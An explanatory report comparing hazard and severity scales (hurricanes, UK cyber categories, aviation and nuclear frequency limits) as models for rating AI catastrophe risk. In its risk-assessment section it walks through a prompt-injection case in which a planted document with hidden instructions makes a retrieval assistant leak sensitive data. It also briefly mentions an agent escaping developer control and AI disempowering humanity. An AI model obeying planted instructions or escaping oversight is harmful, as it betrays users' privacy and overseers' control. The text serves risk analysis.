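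Designers of an AI scale would also have to decide whether to give a model one overall level or separate levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model might be very good at finding software flaws and useless for making a pathogen. The original hurricane scale combined wind and storm surge in a single category, which was a poor guide to the surge from Ike and Charley. Separate levels would avoid this problem but make the label longer.

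Even a well-designed hazard level leaves out exposure and vulnerability, which a catastrophe model also needs. Exposure is the people, property and systems that the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how much harm they suffer when it does. For a hurricane, exposure includes the houses in its path, and vulnerability depends on how strong their roofs are. For an AI model, exposure includes how many people can use it, what tools and permissions they give it, and which hospitals, banks or power companies it can reach. Vulnerability includes how quickly those organisations fix software flaws, whether they keep backups and whether staff would notice an intrusion.

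Suppose two models have the same hazard level for cyberattacks. One company offers its model only to vetted security firms, but criminals still manage to use it for one serious attack a year. The attack has a 1% chance of success because the targets are well defended. The other company publishes its model's weights. Criminals use that model for 20 serious attacks a year, many against small hospitals with old software, and each has a 5% chance of success. On average, the first model leads to 0.01 successful attacks a year and the second leads to one. In this invented example, models with the same hazard level differ a hundredfold in how often they cause harm.

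The nuclear categories hold exposure fixed. Their thresholds are based on the dose to an imaginary person at a set distance from the release, regardless of who lives nearby. The wind scale similarly describes damage to a well-built frame house. An AI scale could define its levels by what a model could do in standard conditions, such as when a moderately skilled user targets a typical company network. This would make models comparable. A regulator who wanted an exceedance frequency would still need data on users and targets, much of which only developers and victims have.

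None of this makes the proposal a bad one, because its levels are meant to decide which safeguards a developer must have. The rating has to be ready before the model reaches any users, when nobody can yet measure its exposure, just as forecasters rate a hurricane while it is still at sea. But counting the models at each level would not show how often disasters happen, because that count, like the number of asteroid warnings, can rise when the danger doesn't.

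## The UK scale for cyber events

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, has rated cyber events from Category 1 to Category 5 since February 2025. Its founders modelled the scale on the one for hurricanes, according to Assured (2025). The hurricane scale is based on wind speed, but the Centre rates a cyber event by how much money organisations lose and how many are affected financially. Of the scales covered so far, this one is closest to an insurer's loss axis.

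Computer Weekly's *UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre begins incident classification work* reports that the Centre began as a joint project of the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans, with CFC funding it at launch. It spent 2024 rating events privately to test its method. A technical committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the former head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre, decides each event's category. Its members come from academia, cybersecurity, public policy, defence and law. SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* reports that none of them work in insurance. This matters because insurers may one day pay claims based on the committee's decisions.

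### From a loss to a category

The Centre considers an event only if it could cost more than £100 million, it affects more than one organisation and there is enough information to assess it (SC Magazine UK, *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*). Staff review the event, collect data and model the loss before the committee chooses a category. techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* gives the target as 30 days from detection, though the Centre expected to take longer in its first year.

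The committee needs the total loss to the UK operations of all affected organisations and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* reports the £1,000 threshold. A £1,000 loss counts the same for a village garage as for a carmaker, so the number of organisations measures how widely the harm spread but gives little indication of how badly any of them suffered.

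The cost of an event and the number of organisations it affects place it on a matrix, much as probability and energy place an asteroid on the Torino grid. An event meets the Category 3 criteria if it costs between £1 billion and £5 billion and affects more than 2,700 organisations. The UK has about 2.7 million registered businesses, so 2,700 is roughly one in a thousand.

The UK scale can cover accidents as well as attacks, whereas INES excludes malicious acts. The Centre describes the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty update to security software crashed computers around the world, as a systemic cyber event.

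### Two retailers, one event

In April 2025, hackers broke into the systems of two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. M&S stopped taking online orders until June. Some of its food suppliers had nowhere else to send goods made under the M&S label. Daily customer spending at the Co-op fell by 11% over the first 30 days, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. The Centre put the combined cost at £270 million to £440 million and rated the attacks as a single Category 2 event.

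Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* gives the Centre's three reasons for combining the attacks. One group was probably responsible for both, the companies disclosed them within days of each other, and the hackers used similar techniques. The same group also claimed an attack on the department store Harrods, but the Centre left it out because too little was known about its cause and impact.

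The decision to group the attacks affects how many events are counted, as well as their size. M&S expected to lose up to £300 million, so its attack would probably have qualified alone. The Co-op's loss looked much smaller and might not have reached £100 million. Rating the two attacks separately could have produced one event or two, and Harrods might have added another. Because of the £100 million minimum, grouping can also determine whether attacks are rated at all. Two attacks costing £60 million each would form one rated event if the same group carried them out, but neither would be rated if two unconnected groups did.

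### Jaguar Land Rover

A cyberattack in late August 2025 forced Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computer systems and stop making cars. On 22 October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the attack Category 3. It estimated a loss of £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, spread over more than 5,000 UK organisations. That appears to be the most any cyber event has cost the UK.

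Most of the loss came from the fall in production at JLR and its suppliers. JLR's UK plants normally build nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, and the Centre modelled the cost to JLR as £108 million for each week without production. A five-week halt therefore cost the company about £540 million. The Centre then assumed that output would rise in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January 2026. If it rose from zero, JLR would lose an average of half its output for nearly 13 weeks, costing it almost another £700 million. Nearly £500 million of that was still a forecast when the Centre announced the category.

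The Centre also had to assume that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent, and some of its evidence was anecdotal. It warned that the loss could be higher if the attackers had damaged the systems that control machinery. The category was still fairly certain, because the whole range from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion lies inside Category 3. It would have been correct even if the committee had overestimated the loss by £800 million.

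### Money inside the tiers

This tolerance for error is the main advantage of the categories over a figure in pounds, but choosing a category still requires estimating the figure. The Centre had to work out profits, fixed costs, supplier losses and a recovery date to reach the £1.9 billion estimate that placed JLR in Category 3, which is the same work an insurer's model would require. The tolerance also disappears near a boundary, since a range of £0.9 billion to £1.2 billion would leave the committee choosing between two categories.

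Because each tier corresponds to a range of financial losses, the scale also permits some arithmetic that an ordinal scale would not. Suppose that Category 3 events happen once every ten years and that each costs between £1 billion and £5 billion. They then cost an average of £100 million to £500 million a year. The same calculation for an INES level would require a separate study of what accidents cost. The Centre's scale is better understood as a measure of financial loss divided into wide bands, so a modeller who adopts it for AI still has to estimate the dollar loss, but only precisely enough to choose a band.

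The bands also miss any harm that the financial estimate doesn't count. The Centre's JLR statement describes suppliers cutting pay and laying off staff, with likely effects on their health, but none of this can change the category. Harm to customers is also left out, and KPMG's *Impact on consumers of cyber attacks*, a study for the UK government, notes that assessments of cyber harm have seldom considered it.

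The Centre's report on an air traffic control failure in September 2026 shows how much it can matter which losses are counted. Controllers stopped all UK departures after two messages collided within about a millisecond and exposed an unknown defect in old software. *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Centre put the cost at £33 million across 70 UK organisations, or £42 million at most. Both figures are well below the minimum for a category. The estimate covers only organisations' losses, but about 450,000 passengers also had their flights cancelled or delayed by more than two hours. Adding £150 for each passenger's trouble would raise the £33 million to just over £100 million.

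An event that causes small financial losses can also be deadly. The 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, cost the company about £33 million. One hospital trust later found that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. The attack would be too small to rate on the UK scale unless the hospitals lost about twice as much as Synnovis did.

The government's own scale handles such cases better. Under the categories published by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), an attack that causes sustained disruption to essential services and leads to loss of life can be a Category 1, whatever its financial cost. Category 1 is the most severe rating on the NCSC's scale but the least severe on the Cyber Monitoring Centre's, so a reader who hears that the M&S attack was "Category 2" could mistakenly place it in the NCSC's second most serious category.

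### What insurers can do with a category

Insurers worry about cyber events that hit thousands of their customers at once. Insurance Post's *Cyber attacks to be given hurricane-like categorisations* suggests the categories could help manage this risk. For example, an insurer could cap what it pays for any event in Category 4 or above, and buy reinsurance that starts to pay at the same point. According to The Insurer's *CFC's pioneering Cyber Monitoring Centre at heart of UK's bold Cyber Re* (2024), the planners of a proposed scheme called Cyber Re wanted to use the Centre's declarations and categories.

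Insurers and policyholders sometimes dispute who was behind an attack, which can decide whether the policy covers it, and small firms may not survive the wait for an answer. Tying the contract to a category would also avoid most of these disputes. Some could remain, because the Centre treated the attacks on M&S and the Co-op as one event partly because of its view of who was behind them.

Waiting for a rating is a problem for small firms, which SCL says need money within days or weeks. The Centre took more than seven weeks to rate the JLR attack, and in the meantime at least one supplier took out a loan backed by its owner's personal assets. Basis risk would also be high, because the category describes the national loss, not each company's. A company bankrupted by a Category 1 event would get nothing from a contract that pays only for Category 3 and above.

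### Three divided by n

Computer Weekly counts two major UK cyber events in 2025, the attacks on the retailers and on JLR. Neither reached Category 4. Treating 2025 as one full year of records, and assuming that events occur independently at a constant rate, gives these frequencies:

| Category | Events in 2025 | 95% range for the frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or above | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
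| 3 or above | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 4 or above | 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 to 3.0 |

An event like the JLR attack might happen five times a year or once in 40 years, and one year of ratings is not enough to tell which.

The upper limit in the last two rows comes from a simple rule. If a type of event has a frequency of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n years without an event, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is

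λ = 3 / n

After one year without a Category 5 event, the bound is three a year. After ten such years it would be 0.3 a year, or one every 3.3 years. To show with the same confidence that Category 5 events happen less than once a century, the Centre would need 300 years without one. (The rule also gives the 41-year figure for a hurricane above 192 mph, from 124 years of US records.)

The bound depends only on the length of the observation period, so it is the same for Category 4, Category 5 and a disaster a thousand times worse. Treating it as an estimate would be a mistake, because a modeller who entered 3 a year for Category 5 would be predicting a national catastrophe every few months.

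If JLR was the most expensive cyber event the UK has had, no earlier one cost more than £5 billion, and using a 25-year record without such a loss would lower the bound to 0.12 a year. But British companies relied far less on shared software in 2000, so the early years are weak evidence of the present rate. This problem is worse for AI. If systems change so quickly that only the last two years are a fair guide to the next, n never exceeds 2 and the bound never falls below 1.5 a year, however long the records become.

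Other countries could add their own records. Computer Weekly reports demand for a similar centre in the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* urges policymakers there and elsewhere to study the British one. Two countries would supply two country-years of data every year, but the data would not be independent, because a failure like CrowdStrike's hits both countries on the same day.

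### Harm through shared systems

The Centre's statement on JLR distinguishes several ways an event can become systemic. The WannaCry malware of 2017 copied itself from one organisation to the next. CrowdStrike's update failed in thousands of companies at once. The JLR attackers hit one company, and the harm reached other companies through cancelled orders.

AI could cause harm in all of these ways. An AI agent might break into one network after another, a faulty model update might disrupt every business that uses the model, or an AI failure at one large manufacturer might leave its suppliers without work. A catastrophe model would need data on which companies depend on which AI systems and who depends on those companies, not only records of the companies' own past failures.

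Suppose 5,000 companies use AI to process orders, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure costing £400,000. If the failures are independent, about 50 companies have one each year, and no single failure comes near the £100 million minimum. If all the companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, most years have no losses, but once a century on average a £2 billion loss meets the criteria for Category 3. The average annual loss is £20 million in both cases, but sharing a model raises the frequency of Category 3 events from practically zero to 0.01 a year.

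Shared AI systems would also make the Centre's rules for grouping attacks harder to apply. If hundreds of unconnected criminals used the same AI tool against British companies in the same week, the attacks would share timing and technique but have different perpetrators. If the Centre grouped them by attacker, each group would probably fall below the £100 million threshold, so the Centre would rate none of them.

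## Frequency limits by severity class in aviation and nuclear power

The UK cyber scale still depends on an estimate of the money lost, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators sort possible failures into severity classes and limit how often failures in each class may happen. Engineers can then show that a design is acceptable without putting a price on a life or an airliner. This is the strongest precedent for an AI risk model that reports tiers instead of dollars, because regulators have paired frequencies with severities for decades.

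### Four classes of aircraft failure

Rule 25.1309 of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers the systems and equipment of large airplanes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these classes and limits, which agree with EASA's:

| Class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
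|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort for passengers, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
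| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the airplane | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

A fifth class, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a frequency for these failures or for minor ones. The limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a calculated frequency up to twice the limit for a major failure and up to three times the limit for the two more severe classes.

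The classes form an ordinal scale. As with INES, the regulators had to judge which injuries, crew problems and losses of safety margin belong in the same class.

Each limit applies to a single failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, not to the whole severity class. If 5,000 airliners of one type each flew 60,000 hours, or 300 million hours in total, a catastrophic condition exactly at its limit would have a 26% chance of happening at least once. A hundred such conditions would together cause about 30 accidents. Airliners in service have far fewer accidents than that, so most conditions must be well below their limits.

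### The origin of one in a billion

British regulators worked out the figure during the development of Concorde in the 1960s. At the time, severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that failures of the airplane's systems caused roughly 10% of them. They therefore wanted failures of all Concorde's systems combined to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

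To check that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the airplane and add up the results, which proved impractical. The regulators instead assumed that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

Sassofia (2024), a training company, describes the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per airplane as an arbitrary assumption in its account of the European standard. If a modern airliner has 300, each could meet its limit and their combined probability could still be three times what the regulators intended. The FAA has kept the figure because airplanes designed under it have been acceptably safe, and it adds that the limits are not targets for the accident rate.

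Manufacturers can't confirm a limit of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, because showing it with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years in the air for one airplane. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and combine the results. If an airplane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

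### Substitutes for a health goal

US nuclear regulation starts from the NRC's goal that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. This means an annual risk of early death below 1 in 2 million for the average person within a mile, and an annual risk of fatal cancer below 1 in 500,000 for the average person within ten miles. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, these figures are based on American death rates from the 1980s that nobody has updated.

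To calculate such a risk, engineers need to know how the reactor fails, which way the wind blows and how fast people leave. For ordinary water-cooled reactors, the NRC therefore uses the frequencies of two earlier steps in the accident as substitutes. The core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel, with a guideline of one per 10,000 reactor-years. The large early release frequency counts only accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate, with a guideline of one per 100,000 reactor-years.

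The substitutes are consistent with the health goals if a bad accident is unlikely to kill any particular neighbour. At one large early release per 100,000 years, the average person within a mile stays below the limit as long as such a release has less than a 5% chance of killing them early (0.05 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 2 million). The same calculation allows a 2% chance of cancer after core damage.

France sets its core damage limit ten times lower than the American one, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. The paper also gives a US limit of 1 in a million for large releases, a broader category that includes late ones. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and require operators to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. They still treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million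 as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

An AI regulator could use similar substitutes, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's escape from its developer's control. Like core damage, either could happen well before anyone is hurt. But the NRC could choose its guidelines only because engineers had studied what follows core damage, and nobody has comparable estimates of how often a stolen model leads to mass deaths.

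### A target line for new reactors

Core damage is a poor measure for some new designs, such as molten salt reactors, whose fuel may already be liquid. Regulators need rules that suit any design, which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls technology-inclusive. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, proposed a method in its guide NEI 18-04 (NEI (2019)). The NRC endorsed a revised version in its *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive, Risk-Informed, and Performance-Based Methodology* (2020).

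Designers list event sequences, each consisting of an initial fault, the successes and failures of the plant's systems, and the outcome. For each sequence they estimate a frequency and the dose that a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. They then compare the two numbers with a line, the frequency-consequence target, which passes through these points:

| Frequency per plant-year | Target dose (millisieverts) | Frequency × dose |
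|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 2 million | 7,500 | 0.004 |

The last column shows that the target is stricter for severe accidents than a fixed limit on frequency times dose would be, because a release 750 times larger than another has to be far more than 750 times rarer.

Suppose a pump fails, a backup valve sticks and some radioactive gas escapes. The designer estimates that this happens once in 1,000 plant-years and causes a dose of 20 millisieverts. The points in the table are joined by straight lines on logarithmic axes, so between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 the target dose is

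D = 10 × 25^(x/2)

where x is the number of tenfold steps below 1 in 100. Here x is 1 and D is 50 millisieverts, so the sequence is below the target by a factor of 2.5.

The designer then repeats the check with pessimistic estimates, which have only a 5% chance of being too low. Suppose these are 3 in 1,000 and 40 millisieverts. Now x is 0.52 and D is 23, so the sequence is above the line. This doesn't disqualify the design, because the NRC treats the line as a guide to what needs attention, not as a legal limit. But the sequence counts as "risk-significant", as does any sequence whose pessimistic estimates reach 1% of the target, so the designer has to examine the pump, the valve and the remaining layers of protection more closely. The designer also recalculates the dose assuming that only equipment with the highest safety classification works. That dose must stay within the NRC's limit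 of 250 millisieverts.

Finally, the designer adds up all the sequences. The expected number of events per year with a boundary dose above 1 millisievert (an exceedance frequency) may not exceed one, and the totals must also meet the two health goals. Without limits on the totals, a designer could split one bad sequence into ten versions, each a tenth as frequent, and move them all below the line. NEI 18-04 also discourages this by grouping similar sequences into families.

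An AI modeller could copy this method by checking each scenario's frequency against the limit for its severity tier, then checking the total frequency for the tier. The AI version needs worked examples before anyone relies on it. *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* tested the nuclear version on example events from a gas-cooled reactor and a liquid-metal reactor.

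### Where regulators stop using numbers

These limits work because the parts and functions of an airplane or a reactor are known, engineers can test most parts separately, and operators have recorded failures for decades. Each industry also has an agreed unit, the flight hour or the reactor-year, so two designs with the same limit face the same requirement.

When one of these conditions is missing, the FAA doesn't require a probability. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much to define a standard scenario. The FAA considers the probability of crew errors infeasible to calculate, so manufacturers consult pilots and human-factors specialists. When complex software can't be tested exhaustively, manufacturers follow a controlled development process, with more checks for software whose malfunction would be more severe.

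AI is more like an aircraft's software and crew than its hydraulic pumps, because safety tests cannot cover everything a model may do. Aviation is therefore a clearer precedent for sorting AI failures into severity classes than for calculating a frequency for each class. A regulator could require more checks for tasks in which an AI failure could be catastrophic, even if nobody could say whether that failure would happen once a decade or once a millennium.

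### Shared causes and limits met on paper

Multiplying failure rates gives an accurate result only if the failures are independent. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The pilots crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died. In the earlier example, a shared cause that disabled all three systems once in 10 million hours would make their loss about a hundred times more frequent than the calculation predicts.

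The FAA acknowledges that failures may not be independent in practice. It recommends separate studies of equipment that sits close together, of outside threats such as fire and bird strikes, and of errors in design or maintenance that could affect several systems at once. It handles burst engines under a different rule that doesn't depend on the one-in-a-billion calculation. For new reactors, the analysis has to include accidents that affect several reactors at one site, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

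Failures with a shared cause would matter even more for AI. A company might use one copy of a model to write code and another to check it for mistakes. If each copy misses 1% of dangerous flaws, both would miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same model may miss exactly the same flaws.

A manufacturer can also meet a limit by putting a failure in the wrong class. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. Pilots could not do so in two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does so. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability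 of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The nuclear figures can also be checked against experience. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the rate in the American guideline they would have had about two core melts. They have had at least five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts as one event, there have been three accidents, which is close to two. Many of these reactors never had to meet the American guideline, so the comparison is better evidence about the industry's record than about whether the guideline works.

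The forum post raises the same worry about AI. Its author wants much stricter limits for AI than for buildings or bridges, but does not want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

### AI thresholds with a frequency and a severity

AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, not on how often it may cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no company that states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity for every risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

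Several groups have proposed the full pair. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) wants regulators to set a tolerance that developers translate into test scores and safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gathered experts from government, industry and universities, whose ideas appear in Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, wants national authorities to approve the more capable systems only after developers have bounded the risk of major harm. Their numbers, where they give any, are illustrations and not recommended limits:

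| Proposal | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | $500 million in damage | Below 1% a year |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | An attacker damages critical infrastructure with a language model's help | At most 10% a year |
| Caputo and colleagues | Serious harm | 1% acceptable, 5% unacceptable, no period given |
| Future of Life Institute | Major harm | Below an authorised level, no number given |

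The missing period in the third row matters a great deal, because a 1% chance every year adds up to 39% over 50 years, far more than a 1% chance over a model's whole lifetime. The Future of Life Institute cites nuclear power as its precedent and puts the US limit on meltdowns at 1 in a million per year, which is a hundred times stricter than the core damage guideline.

Another option is to use expected harm, the product of frequency and severity. Anterola and colleagues use it to compare companies' cyber thresholds, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). If AI raised that by 1%, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year. Like an average annual loss, that figure doesn't distinguish frequent attacks from rare, enormous ones, whereas separate limits for each severity tier would. For biological weapons, they conclude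 that there is too little evidence to give any number.

Thresholds should also be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends. "Serious harm" is too vague to meet this standard without a concrete reference point.

Who should set these limits for AI is also unsettled. In aviation and nuclear power, government agencies decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove they meet the limit. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

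### A unit for AI

A limit per model would be easy to state, but developers release new versions every few months, and a company could stay within the limit by spreading the same activity across more models. A limit per hour of use, which is closer to aviation's flight hour, would suit mistakes that AI agents make in ordinary work, since these should become more common as people use more agents, but not the theft of a model's weights, because a thief needs only one copy, however little people have used the model.

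An annual frequency limit for each developer gives regulators a company to hold responsible, but the total permitted frequency grows with the number of developers. Reactor limits have the same weakness, but most of the people at risk from a reactor live near it, and few people live near many reactors. An AI system can harm people anywhere, so everyone may be exposed to every developer at once. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the combined risk from all the companies.

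The NRC's health goals limit only individual risk, the yearly chance that one person dies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this with societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. A thousand accidents with one death each can produce the same individual risk as one accident with a thousand deaths. The natural starting point for AI catastrophes is therefore a worldwide limit on events per year for each tier.

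### Dividing a worldwide limit

Suppose governments agree that AI should cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people no more than once in 1,000 years, or 0.001 times a year. They set aside 0.0002 for events that involve several developers' systems, whose frequency no single developer could calculate. Eight developers share the remaining 0.0008 equally, so each may cause at most one such event in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. If two more developers start up, each share must fall to 0.00008. If all ten are allowed 0.0001 instead, the total rises to 0.0012, above the limit of 0.001.

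Equal shares are simple but probably unfair, since one developer may have a hundred times as many users as another. Shares based on use would favor the largest companies and leave newcomers with almost nothing. Governments could also let developers trade shares, which would keep the total the same but might concentrate the risk in one company. *CENTRY* describes a similar problem within a single AI system, where the datasets, hardware and models can together stay within a risk budget even though one of them exceeds its share.

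Adding the shares works only if someone counts each event once. If a criminal uses one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code, each company could leave the attack out of its count by saying the other was responsible. The reserve of 0.0002 is meant for such cases, but its size would be as arbitrary as the figure of a hundred failure conditions for Concorde.

The total could also rise if developers counted only marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many organisations increasingly rely on marginal risk and that developers choose different baselines. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add 0.0001 events a year compared with the models already available. Ten releases that each added this amount would raise the frequency by 0.001, the whole worldwide limit, even though every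 developer had followed the rule.

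## Six harm severity levels in a risk assessment method for AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and to estimate how likely and how harmful each sequence is. In April 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors assign each possible harm a likelihood band and one of six severity levels.

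### One risk from hazard to likelihood

Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and surroundings, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harmful things the system could succeed at as well as useful things it could fail to do.

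Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that answers questions using a store of documents. The path to harm has six parts:

1. The assistant can add outside documents to its store.
2. An attacker writes a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. The assistant processes the document and stores it.
4. A routine question later leads the assistant to retrieve the document and follow the instructions.
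5. The assistant sends sensitive data to someone who should not have it.
6. The people described in the data lose their privacy.

Assessors can also work backwards from a harm to its possible causes. They then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply. The example has no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an attacker plants such a document this year, a 30% chance that the assistant obeys it, and a 5% chance that the leak then costs at least $200 million. The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003, or about 1 in 333. The 30% could come from a red-team test, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

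The method has nine likelihood bands, numbered from 8 (most likely) to 0 (least likely). Most span a factor of ten. The leak is in band 6, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The table gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a band, but some are in the wrong one. It puts rolling two sixes three times in a row in band 6, although the chance is 1 in 46,656, which belongs in band 4. It also lists four of a kind as less likely than a straight flush, when it is more likely (1 in 4,165).

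### Anchors for the six levels

A loss of $200 million is the threshold for Level 2. These are the minimum figures for each level, with some of the comparisons that Wisakanto and colleagues offer:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more | Comparable event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Plane crash |
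| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn enough to live | Third World War |

Two of these figures look like misprints. The damage thresholds for Levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 all equal $10 million per death, so the one for Level 4 should probably be $400 billion. Katrina supports this reading, because it did about $125 billion of damage and would be Level 4 under the printed threshold. The unemployment thresholds follow a pattern of 300 long-term job losses per death, so the one for Level 5, which corresponds to 3.5 million deaths, would be about a billion people rather than the printed 15,000.

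The remaining anchors are qualitative:

| Level | International relations | Economy | Environment | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small trade sanctions | Temporary disruption of an industry | Local chemical spill | Large, costly protests |
| 2 | Border skirmishes | Crisis at a major company | Major oil spill | Riots in several cities |
| 3 | Limited regional war | Large fall in world markets | Major industrial accident | Widespread riots or martial law |
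| 4 | Major powers fight in a strategic region | Vast drop in global trade | Rapid ice sheet collapse | Several states severely destabilised |
| 5 | Large-scale invasion | Collapse of the global financial system | Runaway climate change | Order breaks down in dozens of countries |
| 6 | Nuclear war between major powers | Collapse of the global economy, or AI captures nearly all value | Global ecosystem collapse | Widespread collapse of civilisation |

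These columns let assessors rate the loss of institutions. No column covers losing control of AI, but a separate table of examples places a system that disempowers humanity at Level 6.

The scale covers a far wider range than most of the others. The casualty and damage thresholds in California's and New York's AI laws, 50 people or $1 billion, fall within Level 2. So does the £1.9 billion attack on Jaguar Land Rover.

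### A running product of Fibonacci numbers

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. Wisakanto and colleagues set the upper end of each level, in deaths, by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with the eighth:

upper end of level n = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

| Level | New factor | Upper end (deaths) | Threshold of the next level |
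|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 34 | 714 | 700 |
| 3 | 55 | 39,270 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 89 | 3,495,030 | 3.5 million |
| 5 | 144 | 503,284,320 | 500 million |
| 6 | 233 | 117,265,246,560 | None |

The rounded thresholds match the formula closely. The last product is about 14 times the world's population, so Level 6 in practice ends at human extinction. That level therefore groups the death of 6% of humanity with the death of everyone.

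The upper ends of Levels 2 to 5 are 34, 55, 89 and 144 times the upper end of the level before. Moving up one level is therefore a larger increase at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Going from the Level 2 threshold to the Level 3 threshold adds 680 deaths and multiplies the toll by 35, while going from Level 5 to Level 6 adds almost 500 million and multiplies it by 143.

Wisakanto and colleagues say this growth reflects how AI harms can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. Cascades are a good reason for a scale to cover a huge range, but they don't explain why the steps should widen. INES, for example, covers large releases with equal tenfold steps. Wisakanto and colleagues offer no data showing that AI harms grow in Fibonacci ratios, and they chose the starting number because it gave practical thresholds.

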